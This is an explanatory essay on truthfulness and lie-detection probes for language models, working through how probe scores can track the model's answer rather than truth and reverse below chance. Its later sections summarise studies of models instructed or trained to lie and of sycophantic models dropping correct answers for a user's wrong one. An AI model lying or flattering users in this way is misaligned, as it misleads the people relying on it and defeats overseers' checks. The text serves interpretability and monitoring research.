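# Telling a truth signal from an answer signal in probes of language models

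## What a truthfulness probe is and which quantities it can confuse

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a score for how likely a statement or answer is to be true. Researchers run text through the language model without changing it, record the numbers it computes, and fit the classifier to those numbers using their own true/false labels. Language models output falsehoods, sometimes when other evidence suggests that the right information was present internally, and a probe might catch errors that nobody could spot from the text alone. But in most experiments truth is correlated with other things, above all with which answer the model gave, and a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting any of them.

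### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own contribution. An activation is this list at a given layer and token position. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 320 activations, and whoever builds a probe must choose which to use.

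Most people use the activation at the last token, because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole sentence. The exact position still matters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the biggest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

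A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers speak of a "truth direction". One common way to find the weights is logistic regression:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ the average activation over the training set, and w the list of weights. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for the true examples and close to 0 for the false ones. The other common way needs no training at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

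w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark favor this difference of class means, arguing that logistic regression can tilt its weights to cancel interference from an unrelated feature. The tilted direction separates the data well but is no longer the direction along which truth varies. When they added each method's direction to a model's activations to make it treat false statements as true, or subtracted it for the opposite effect, the difference of means did better than the alternatives in seven of eight conditions. But neither method is specific to truth. The difference of means captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of text.

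### Rankings and reversals

Researchers often summarize a probe's performance with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and an exactly backward ranking gives 0.

| Statement | True? | Probe P | Probe Q |
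|---|---|---|---|
| Agadir is in Morocco | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lima is in Peru | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agadir is in Chile | no | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lima is in Kenya | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. Probe P scores the true statement higher in every pair except Lima in Peru (0.6) against Agadir in Chile (0.7), so its AUROC is 0.75. Probe Q scores the true statement higher only in that pair, so its AUROC is 0.25. Q's scores are P's scores subtracted from 1, so Q carries as much information about these statements as P does. Q shows a "sign reversal", which means that a probe ranks examples in the opposite order to their label and its AUROC falls below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.25 on several hundred statements would need an explanation, but on four it would mean little, since random scores do that badly one time in three. Poulis and colleagues report an extreme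 case, in which a probe from layers 4 to 10, fitted to plain statements about cities, had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not".

Some ways of scoring a probe cannot show a reversal. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fitted probes without true/false labels, so the fit did not determine which end of the direction meant "Yes". For each test set, they reported the accuracy of the better of the two possible readings. This convention is fair for their purpose, but it means accuracy can never fall below one half.

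### Whose words the probe scores

In the simplest experiments, the researcher writes the statements and the model only processes them. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. They trained a classifier (a small neural network, not a linear probe) on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. In this design the researcher controls the truth label and the model gives no answer that could be confused with it, but the classifier's results may still depend on the wording of the sentences.

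Other experiments score text that the model wrote, so the label becomes correctness and the model determines which answers appear in the data. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier this way, on 245 factual sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote and three people checked. The classifier, still fitted to the supplied statements, reached 64% accuracy at the best layer, with an AUROC of 0.76. The gap between those figures comes partly from the cut-off, which led the classifier to label about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. A stricter cut-off raised accuracy to 71%. Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of the input and the correctness of the output as separate subjects with separate literatures, which seems right. The distinction matters in *Not One Belief* (2026), where a probe was fitted to a model's answers in the first turn of a conversation and then left unchanged.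 On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

The remaining design makes the model answer falsely, through an instruction or a reward in training. This design is the closest to the lie detector people want, but its results are the hardest to interpret because researchers often fit the probe on truthful behaviour first. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recounts from earlier work that such a fit does not show whether the probe learned the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same when the model answers truthfully.

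### One question, six labels

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is Agadir in Morocco?" At least six labels apply to that exchange. The truth value is the right answer, here Yes, whatever the model does. The answer given is what the model outputs or what the researcher inserts in its place. Correctness is whether the answer given matches the truth value. The prescribed answer is the one the instructions or the reward call for, which may be false. The output token is the literal symbol, which might be "Yes" or a letter or digit that stands for Yes. Self-judgement is the model's verdict when asked separately whether its answer was correct.

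The table compares the plain case with two situations in which the labels differ. In the last column, the prompt tells the model to answer honestly and to write A for No and B for Yes, but the model gets the answer wrong.

| Label | Honest instruction, right answer | Instruction to answer falsely | Honest instruction, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer given | Yes | No | No |
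| Correctness | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Prescribed answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output token | "Yes" | "No" | "A" |
| Self-judgement | correct | incorrect | correct |

The self-judgements are likely but not certain. When asked, a model may well rate a false answer that it was instructed to give as true, or rate its own mistake as false.

In the plain case all six labels agree, so a high score is compatible with every one of them. When the model is told to answer falsely, a low score rules out the truth value, which has not changed, but none of the other five. The honest mistake helps further, because a probe that follows self-judgement or the prescribed answer should score it high, while one that follows correctness should score it low. The three cases still can't separate correctness from the answer given. The right answer is Yes in all of them, so the model is right exactly when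 it answers Yes. Separating the two takes a question whose right answer is No, such as "Is Agadir in Chile?"

Earlier work has already drawn these distinctions. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to the factuality of declarative statements and explicitly exclude correct question answering, deception, and compliance with a request for a wrong answer. Their example of compliance is a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer about Paris and gets "Paris is in Egypt". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) raise a further concern, about the truth value itself, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no information either way, so a researcher's label of "false" may not correspond to anything inside the model.

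### A short history

The current line of work starts with Burns and colleagues, who wrote out each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and looked for a direction along which the two versions got confident and opposite scores. Because the versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions to remove the effect of the word. Their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A prefix of wrongly answered questions badly misled only one model, whose accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% while the probe's held steady. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained on labelled data and claimed that a model's internal state can reveal that a sentence it has just produced is false. Later that year, Marks and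 Tegmark argued for a linear direction, using cleaner datasets and interventions on the activations. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

### How far the probes carry over

That last result is impressive, but later work has mostly found its limits. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, note that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements and that their classifier fails on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe fitted to single facts about cities also worked in later layers on conjunctions of two facts, but not on statements that count how many cities in a list of five are in a given country. A probe fitted to lists of two cities did no better on the five-city statements, with an AUROC of 0.57, but one fitted directly to them reached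 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction. Just putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the fitted direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark saw transfer improve with size, so some of these limits may be weaker in larger models.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the usual true/false probes transferred poorly between subjects such as cities, medicines and word meanings. The same probes often confidently classified statements about invented places and medicines as true or false. The models couldn't have known anything about these, so the probes must have been responding to something other than knowledge.

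There is also the temptation to read a mismatch between probe and output as a lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three question sets. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs every time, by less than a point for GPT-J on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and by about 20 points on the factual claims of CREAK. They then sorted the disagreements:

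- In "confabulation", the output is confident and wrong while the probe is merely unsure.
- In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output each do better on different questions.
- In "deception", a word they keep in quotation marks, the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

Only CREAK had a sizeable number of "deception" cases, and it had many probe errors too. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, and the models on none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ's science questions and by 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Both models are tiny by present standards, so the proportions may not hold today, but a probe can still beat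 the output without the model holding back any truth.

### What a high or reversed score might follow

Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text, without using truth labels. These probes classified truth accurately on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95), but did worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. A probe that tracks something other than truth can therefore look like a good truth probe on one dataset and a reversed one on another.

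Researchers can't choose what a real truth probe learns. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a standard probe scored 0.982 on a test built around the likelihood of text and 0.070 on a test built around compliance. The paper describes the same probe's score of around 0.6 on role-played false personas as close to chance, so 0.070 is far below chance. When a probe scores high or reverses like this, which of the quantities in the Agadir table is it tracking?

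A truthfulness probe may track one of three quantities. The first is the model's representation of what is true, in which case a reversal under instructions to lie means that the representation itself has changed. The second is the answer, either its meaning or just its token. A reversal then requires only a change in which answers go with which label, not a change in any representation of truth. The third is the model's endorsement of its answer, which *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines. A probe that tracks endorsement would give a high score to a mistake the model endorses, and a low score to a false answer that the model gave on request and would reject if asked.

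## How a signal about the answer scores as truth or as its reverse

For a Yes/No question, an answer is correct exactly when it matches the truth value, so any two of truth value, answer and correctness determine the third. So if a probe detects only the answer, the mix of questions and the model's error rates determine its AUROC for correctness. The worked examples below use made-up sets of questions, not experimental results.

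### Fixing one of the three quantities

| Truth value | Answer given | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | yes |
| Yes | No | no |
| No | Yes | no |
| No | No | yes |

If the right answer to every question in a set is Yes, as in the Agadir example, only the top two rows can occur, so the labels "correct" and "said Yes" always match. This is the fixed-truth confound. A researcher could create it without noticing, for example by only asking whether cities are in the countries where they really are. If every right answer is No, only the bottom two rows can occur and the labels are always opposite, because saying Yes is always wrong. The same problem can arise with answers other than Yes and No. If the right answer is always "Morocco", the model is correct exactly when it says "Morocco".

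If correctness is held fixed instead, a model that is always right produces only the first and last rows, where the answer equals the truth value. This is the ambiguity that affects probes fitted on truthful behaviour, and it also arises when the questions are so easy that the model never gets them wrong. A model that is always wrong produces only the middle rows, where the answer is the opposite of the truth value. This reversal requires exactly two possible answers, because with more than two, a wrong answer rules out only one possibility.

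In the last case, the researcher inserts "Yes" after every question, so the inserted answer is correct exactly when the right answer is Yes. A probe fitted to these examples may have learned to detect the right answer without comparing it with the inserted word. If the researcher then inserted "No" after the same questions, such a probe would rank every wrong inserted answer above every correct one.

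A model can also settle on one answer on its own. If it answers Yes to everything, it is wrong on exactly the No questions, which make up half of a balanced set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports two models, trained to answer falsely in certain contexts, that gave false answers there at rates of 0.465 and 0.535. Each gave the same answer to every question in those contexts. A rate near one half can therefore look like partly learned lying when the answer doesn't depend on the truth.

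### The AUROC of a score that only records "Yes"

Most datasets don't fix any of the three completely, so the effect of a partial link matters. For example, suppose a score is 1 when the model said Yes and 0 when it said No, where a is the share of Yes among the correct answers and b is the share of Yes among the wrong answers.

To get the AUROC for correctness, draw one correct and one wrong answer at random. The score puts them in the right order when the correct one is a Yes and the wrong one is a No, which has probability a(1 − b). It ties when both are Yes or both are No, and a tie counts as half. So:

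AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

All that counts is how much more common Yes is among the correct answers than among the wrong ones.

Let p be the share of questions whose right answer is Yes, and suppose the model has the same error rate e on Yes questions and No questions. Correct Yes answers make up p(1 − e) of all answers, and correct answers in total make up 1 − e, so a = p. A wrong Yes can only come from a No question. Wrong Yes answers make up (1 − p)e of all answers, out of a total e that are wrong, so b = 1 − p. Then:

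AUROC = ½ + ½[p − (1 − p)] = p

The error rate cancels, so the AUROC equals p, the share of Yes questions, as long as the model gets some questions right and some wrong. The score gets 0.8 when p = 0.8, 0.5 when p = 0.5, and 0.2 when p = 0.2. Somebody who saw only the 0.8 would probably report a decent correctness probe, while somebody who saw only the 0.2 might start looking for a reason why the model represents correctness backwards.

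It helps to count the pairs. Take 100 questions, 80 of them with the right answer Yes, and a 25% error rate. The model gives 60 correct Yes answers and 20 wrong No answers on the Yes questions, then 15 correct No answers and 5 wrong Yes answers on the No questions. That makes 75 correct and 25 wrong answers, or 1,875 pairs:

- In 1,200 pairs both answers come from Yes questions, and the score gets every one of them right.
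- In 75 pairs both come from No questions, and the score gets every one of them backwards.
- The other 600 pairs mix the two kinds of question, and the score ties on all of them.

Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of (1,200 + 300) / 1,875 = 0.8. But the AUROC is 1 among the Yes questions alone and 0 among the No questions alone. These two values hold for any p, since the mix of questions only changes how much each group contributes to the total. At p = 0.5, a quarter of the pairs are ranked correctly, a quarter are reversed and half are ties. The overall AUROC is then 0.5, the same as for a probe that found nothing, even though the score records the answer perfectly.

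Real probes detect the answer less reliably. If the score depends only on the answer, plus noise, and ranks a random Yes above a random No with probability r, the AUROC for correctness is ½ + (r − ½)(a − b). With r = 0.9 and p = 0.8, it is 0.74 overall, 0.9 among the Yes questions and 0.1 among the No questions. The separation is weaker, but among the No questions the score still usually ranks wrong answers above right ones.

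### Why balancing the questions is not enough

The natural remedy is to ask equal numbers of questions whose true answer is Yes and questions whose true answer is No. The "said Yes" score then has an overall AUROC of 0.5 if the error rate is the same in both groups. The error rates are guaranteed to be equal if the dataset contains exactly one right and one wrong answer to every question, because half the answers in each group are then wrong. The role-play dataset in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* pairs a true response with a false one for each question, and the pipeline that wrote the questions was meant to produce equal numbers of Yes and No truths.

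When the model supplies its own answers, the experimenter doesn't control the error rates. For example, a model might get 10% wrong on 100 questions whose correct answer is Yes and 30% wrong on 100 whose correct answer is No. It then gives 160 correct answers, of which 90 are Yes (a = 0.5625), and 40 wrong answers, of which 30 are Yes (b = 0.75). The AUROC is ½ + ½(0.5625 − 0.75), or about 0.41.

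The reason is the model's response bias toward Yes. It answers Yes 120 times, and 75% of those answers are right. It answers No 80 times, and 87.5% of those are right. A Yes is therefore a mild sign of error, and any probe that gives Yes answers higher scores will have an AUROC below chance. If the model got every Yes question right and still got 30% of the No questions wrong, the AUROC would fall to 0.29, even though the questions are balanced and 85% of the answers are correct.

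| Share of Yes questions | Errors on Yes questions | Errors on No questions | AUROC of "said Yes" for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.59 |

In every row, the AUROC is 1 among the Yes questions and 0 among the No questions.

The score of 0.41 reflects a real difference, since this model's Yes answers are right less often than its No answers. But counting the correct answers of each kind would show this without using any activations. The score is exactly 0.5 when Yes and No answers are right equally often, which depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the choice of questions.

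Graders can also create the link. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) separates the AUROC against true correctness from the AUROC against a grader's verdict, and distinguishes grading errors that are independent of the score from those that are correlated with it. Independent errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but can't move it past 0.5 unless the grader is worse than chance. Correlated errors are more of a problem here because they can move the AUROC away from 0.5. Suppose a model gets 20% of each group in a balanced set wrong, so that "said Yes" has an AUROC of 0.5 against true correctness. If the grader passes half of the wrong Yes answers and catches all the wrong No answers, the AUROC against the grader's verdict is 0.60.

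### When the model starts to lie

Lie-detection experiments often score a probe against truth value rather than correctness. To interpret these scores, it helps to know that replacing every label with its opposite changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x.

Keep every score as it is and swap the labels, so that positives become negatives. Each pair of a positive and a negative is still such a pair, but now the other member is supposed to score higher. Every pair the score had in the right order is now in the wrong order, and the reverse. Ties still count half. Therefore:

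AUROC(score, label) + AUROC(score, opposite label) = 1

Reversing the score instead of the label has the same effect, as it did for probes P and Q. *The Truth Was Never Gone* applies the rule to a game in which a model should tell the truth to one party and the opposite to another, and its measurements match the rule to within rounding error at all 751 combinations of model run and layer. According to the paper, this match only checks the code. The rule holds for any score, including one that tracks truth, so the fact that the two numbers add up to one can't show what the probe learned.

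Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe while a model answers honestly and correctly, and the probe happens to detect the model's answer. If the model then starts lying on every question, its answers become the opposite of the truth values. If the probe still detects the answer with an AUROC of 0.95, its AUROC for truth is 0.05.

Partial lying gives values in between. If the model lies on a share d of the Yes questions and the same share of the No questions, then it says Yes on 1 − d of the Yes questions and on d of the No questions. The "said Yes" score therefore has a truth AUROC of:

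½ + ½[(1 − d) − d] = 1 − d

The AUROC is 0.8 when the model lies on 20% of the questions, 0.5 when it lies on half, and 0.1 when it lies on 90%. As a model learned to lie during training, the AUROC would therefore fall from above chance to below it. On a graph, this could easily be mistaken for knowledge that fades and then inverts.

When the model is supposed to lie, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth value, whether or not the model lies. A probe that reads the prescribed answer perfectly therefore has a truth AUROC of 0 at every d. This makes it easier to tell which answer a probe tracks in models that lie only some of the time than in models that lie reliably.

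The score also depends on whether the label is the truth value or correctness. Against correctness, "said Yes" scores p however often the model lies, as long as it sometimes lies and sometimes doesn't. On balanced questions with d = 0.9, "said Yes" scores 0.1 against the truth value and 0.5 against correctness on the same answers, so two papers could report these different numbers for one probe without disagreeing.

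The label opposite to truth can also be something other than an answer, such as compliance with an instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* designed its compliance test to make the two exact opposites. The model gets a simple sum and an instruction to put the result in square brackets. The correct result appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the wrong result follows it. By the complement rule, the standard probe's score of 0.070 for truth on this test is a score of 0.930 for compliance. This doesn't prove that the probe reads compliance in general, since any other difference that coincides with following the format would explain the score equally well.

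The same arithmetic applies to probes trained to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calculates how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". With equal numbers of both instructions, the agreement rate is the average of how often the model tells the truth under the honest instruction and how often it lies under the deceptive one. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels agree on 87.5% of trials.

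If we replace "said Yes" with "told to lie" and "correct" with "lied" in the AUROC formula, we get an AUROC of about 0.88 for detecting lies. This signal depends only on the instruction, so it is constant across the trials with the deceptive instruction. It therefore can't separate the lies in those trials from the fifth of answers that are true, and its AUROC there is 0.5.

### Reversals that come from splitting the data

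How the researcher splits the examples into training and test sets can also produce a reversal, even when the model behaves the same way throughout.

Suppose every answer string in a dataset occurs exactly twice, once as a right answer and once as a wrong one. "Lima", for example, is right for the capital of Peru and wrong for the capital of Chile. Across the whole dataset, the string alone gives no information about correctness. But if one member of each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, every string's label is reversed between the two sets. A probe that simply memorises strings then scores every wrong answer in the test set above every right one, so its AUROC is 0.

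An ordinary random split doesn't help much. If 80% of the examples go into training, about 80% of the test examples have their partner in the training set and get a reversed score. The strings in the other 20% are new to the probe, and I am assuming the probe gives them a neutral score. When the test compares a right answer with a wrong one, the scores are tied if both strings are new and backwards otherwise. Ties make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the comparisons and each counts as half, so the AUROC is about 0.02. Removing the answer-identity confound from the whole dataset has created the opposite confound between the training and test sets.

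A milder version of this came up in a forum discussion. As a control, Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reran some probing experiments on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with the weights shuffled within each parameter. Some of the probes had accuracies below 50%, and a reader asked how that was possible, because a probe with nothing to learn should do no worse than guessing.

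Marks answered with an example about India. If most of the training statements that mention India are true, the probe may learn to label such statements true. But if the full dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, most of those left for the test set must be false. Another commenter restated this with ten statements about India, five true and five false.

The explanation is plausible given the sizes of the dataset and its groups. Training used 2,400 statements, 80% of the 3,000 in the dataset, while each activation had 5,120 numbers. With more weights than examples, logistic regression can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if it has to use the names of countries to do so. Holding out a statement also skews a small group more than a large one. Holding out one true statement from the ten about India leaves four true and five false, so only 44%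 of the rest are true. Holding out one from a balanced thousand leaves 499 true and 500 false, which is still almost even.

Marks agreed that the split had made the training and test sets dependent and thought this was enough to explain the low accuracies. The experiment was then rerun on 10,000 generated texts to check that accuracies far below 50% don't occur with more data. But the texts and labels changed too, so the rerun couldn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Another commenter suggested drawing both sets with replacement from the full data, which would remove the dependence but leave some overlap between them.

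### Why answer and truth value cannot be added up to correctness

Everything so far concerned a probe that reads the answer alone. One might hope that a linear probe with access to both the answer and the truth value could combine them into correctness. It can't, and the proof takes a few lines. Write A = 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No, and T likewise for the truth value. A linear score has the form:

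s = αA + βT + γ

The two correct cases (Yes to a Yes question, No to a No question) score α + β + γ and γ. The two wrong cases score α + γ and β + γ. Both pairs add up to α + β + 2γ. If both correct cases scored above some cut-off and both wrong cases below it, the correct pair would have the larger sum, so no choice of weights can separate the correct cases from the wrong ones this way.

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. Correctness is the negation of XOR, because an answer is correct when it matches the truth value. A linear cut-off can get at most three of the four cases right. With α = β = 1 and γ = 0, for example, a probe that calls an answer correct when s is above 1.5 wrongly rejects the correct No answers and gets the rest right. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75%. Its AUROC is still exactly 0.5, as it is for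 any α and β when γ = 0, because for every pair of correct and incorrect answers that a weight ranks in the right order, it ranks another pair in the wrong order. A probe with 75% accuracy may therefore have no information about correctness beyond the separate values of the answer and the truth.

A language model's layers include non-linear steps, and a single such step can compute whether the answer and the truth value are both Yes. Let A be the answer and T the truth value, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and let B be 1 when both are Yes and 0 otherwise. Then 1 − A − T + 2B equals 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. If an earlier layer has computed something like B, a linear probe on a later layer can read correctness directly.

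The forum post was mainly about whether models compute such combinations. Rohin Shah had claimed in an earlier exchange that a model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought the claim absurd, set out to refute it, and found that it held in every case tested. One case was the XOR of whether a statement starts with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". The result may not be universal. A commenter on the post who tried something similar on another model got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR, which is no better than the three-out-of-four cut-off. The commenter stressed that these results were preliminary.

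If correctness is linearly available alongside the answer, a probe fitted to fixed-truth data can use either or both. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Yes questions A and C are identical, so a probe fitted there could give the answer a weight u and correctness a weight v, in any mixture. On No questions C = 1 − A, so the score uA + vC is u for a wrong answer and v for a correct one. The ranking is backwards if u is larger and right if v is larger. If they are equal, the score is constant and the AUROC is 0.5. A reversal on the No questions therefore shows that the probe gave the answer more weight than correctness, which can happen even if the model represents correctness perfectly well.

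The same reasoning led Marks to a general worry that a feature that never varies in the training data can still make a probe fail once it changes. A commenter replied that basic features probably vary more strongly in the activations than combinations of them do, so a probe would mostly pick up the basic feature and keep working after the change. This tendency helps when the researcher wants the basic feature, but it would make a reversal more likely in a correctness probe, where the answer is the basic feature and correctness is the combination.

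## The view that a reversed probe shows a changed representation of truth

The simplest reading of a reversed score is that the probe still works and the model has changed. On this view, the probe found the direction along which the model represents truth, and then an instruction, some context or further training altered how truth appears along it. This view deserves to be taken seriously because an activation depends on all the earlier text, so a prompt that asks for lies can affect how the model processes every later statement. A model also need not use the same direction for truth in every setting. Reversals also happen when the model gives no answer, as with the early-layer probe of Poulis and colleagues that scored near 0 on statements containing "not".

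### What has to change for the ranking to reverse

A simple model of the activations makes the view more precise. Suppose a statement's activation is

h = m + t·d + noise

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, m is the average over a balanced set, and d is half the difference between the class means. A researcher fits a probe with weights w under honest instructions and applies it unchanged in a second condition, where m and d have become m′ and d′. True statements now outscore false ones by 2(w · d′) on average.

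A change in m shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. If the noise is symmetric and the same for both classes, the AUROC falls below 0.5 exactly when w · d′ is negative. A difference-of-means probe has weights along d, so a reversal requires an angle of more than 90° between d and d′.

This leaves open what a reversal means. The activations are identical whether t changes sign because the model now represents true statements as false, or d changes sign because the model has only reversed its code for truth. Also, d can include the answer that the model is about to give.

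### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had models judge statements with one word, "True" or "False". One prompt demanded honesty, one was neutral, and one told the model to be deceptive and judge the statement incorrectly. On plain affirmative statements, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the truth 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, compared with 98% and 16% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Other models complied less. Mistral-7B was still right 92% of the time when told to lie, and Gemma-2-2B stayed close to 50% on six of seven kinds of statement, possibly because it gave nearly every statement the same answer.

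For the Llama and Gemma-9B models, Long and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each layer and prompt at the last token before the answer, using 5,000 balanced examples. They labeled each example with the prescribed answer, which matches the truth value under the honest and neutral prompts and is its opposite under the deceptive prompt. The probes did well under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

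Balancing the examples doesn't separate truth from the prescribed answer, because within each condition one determines the other. Refitting the probe also hides any reversal, since a probe trained on opposite labels can learn opposite weights. The high accuracy under the deceptive prompt is therefore expected whether the activations encode the truth, the prescribed answer or both.

Long and colleagues conclude that, despite what their title suggests, the factual signal survives and later layers change which word comes out. They concede that their probes can't prove this causally. Their evidence is that a single mid-layer hyperplane predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. But if one set of weights did that, it would classify the same statement as true under one prompt and false under another, so it would be tracking the instructed answer. Since they fitted separate probes,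 they probably mean only that the same layer works each time. That is compatible with a surviving truth signal but doesn't establish one.

Long and colleagues' evidence for a "flip" comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. They averaged the features over a whole dataset under each prompt and compared the averages. The honest and neutral averages stayed close in every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive average moved sharply away from them between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, even on messy open-domain claims.

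This is a real change inside the model, but averaging over true and false statements removes most of the difference between them. The average mainly reflects the change in m, which words like "dishonest" in the prompt could cause without affecting how the model represents truth.

### A user with the wrong answer

A model can also abandon a correct answer without any instruction to lie. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed each model's agreement rate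 by at most 4.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, rather than a truth probe, to see how strongly each layer favored the letters A to D. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the right letter nor the user's letter was ahead in the first ten layers. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, a preference for the right letter developed around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included it, the user's letter moved ahead at about layer 19, and no layer strongly favored the right one.

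Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. The result is good evidence that the user's opinion affects the computation well before the output. But the logit lens measures support for an answer letter, so a layer could still represent the right answer along a direction that the output layer doesn't use. The user also never states the correct answer in this design, so agreeing with the user always means being wrong.

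They also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, inserting the activation from the run without the opinion cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. This shows that the swapped activations affect the answer. But the swap was at layer 32, Llama's last, where replacing the activation is close to replacing the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether earlier layers still represented truth.

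### Where truth probes miss or reverse

The strongest evidence for the view is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026). They wrote or adapted five kinds of statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), balancing true and false within each kind. Most statements appear as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact". On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted to any one kind worked on the others, but the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two new datasets.

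The first set contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU to get its unprompted answers, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. In a lie, the model drops its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user states the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The answer letters differ within a pair, but the design doesn't tie any particular letter to lying. The probes did about as badly when the set was limited to questions the model had originally answered correctly.

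The second dataset puts true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement is labeled a lie in this dataset because it violates what the user expects. The labels are therefore the opposite of the truth values, so the probes' score of about 0.55 becomes about 0.45 against literal truth. The direction that separates true from false statements after "Please tell me a fact" thus hardly separates them after the dishonest prompt. The model's choice of answer can't explain this, because the researchers supplied the statements.

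An AUROC near 0.5 after the dishonest prompt is close to what the view predicts, but it can also occur when the model represents truth exactly as before. When the user asks for a fact, a true statement is also what the user asked for, so a probe fitted on such prompts may give weight to both properties. After the dishonest prompt, the two properties shift the probe's score in opposite directions, and they cancel if their weights are similar.

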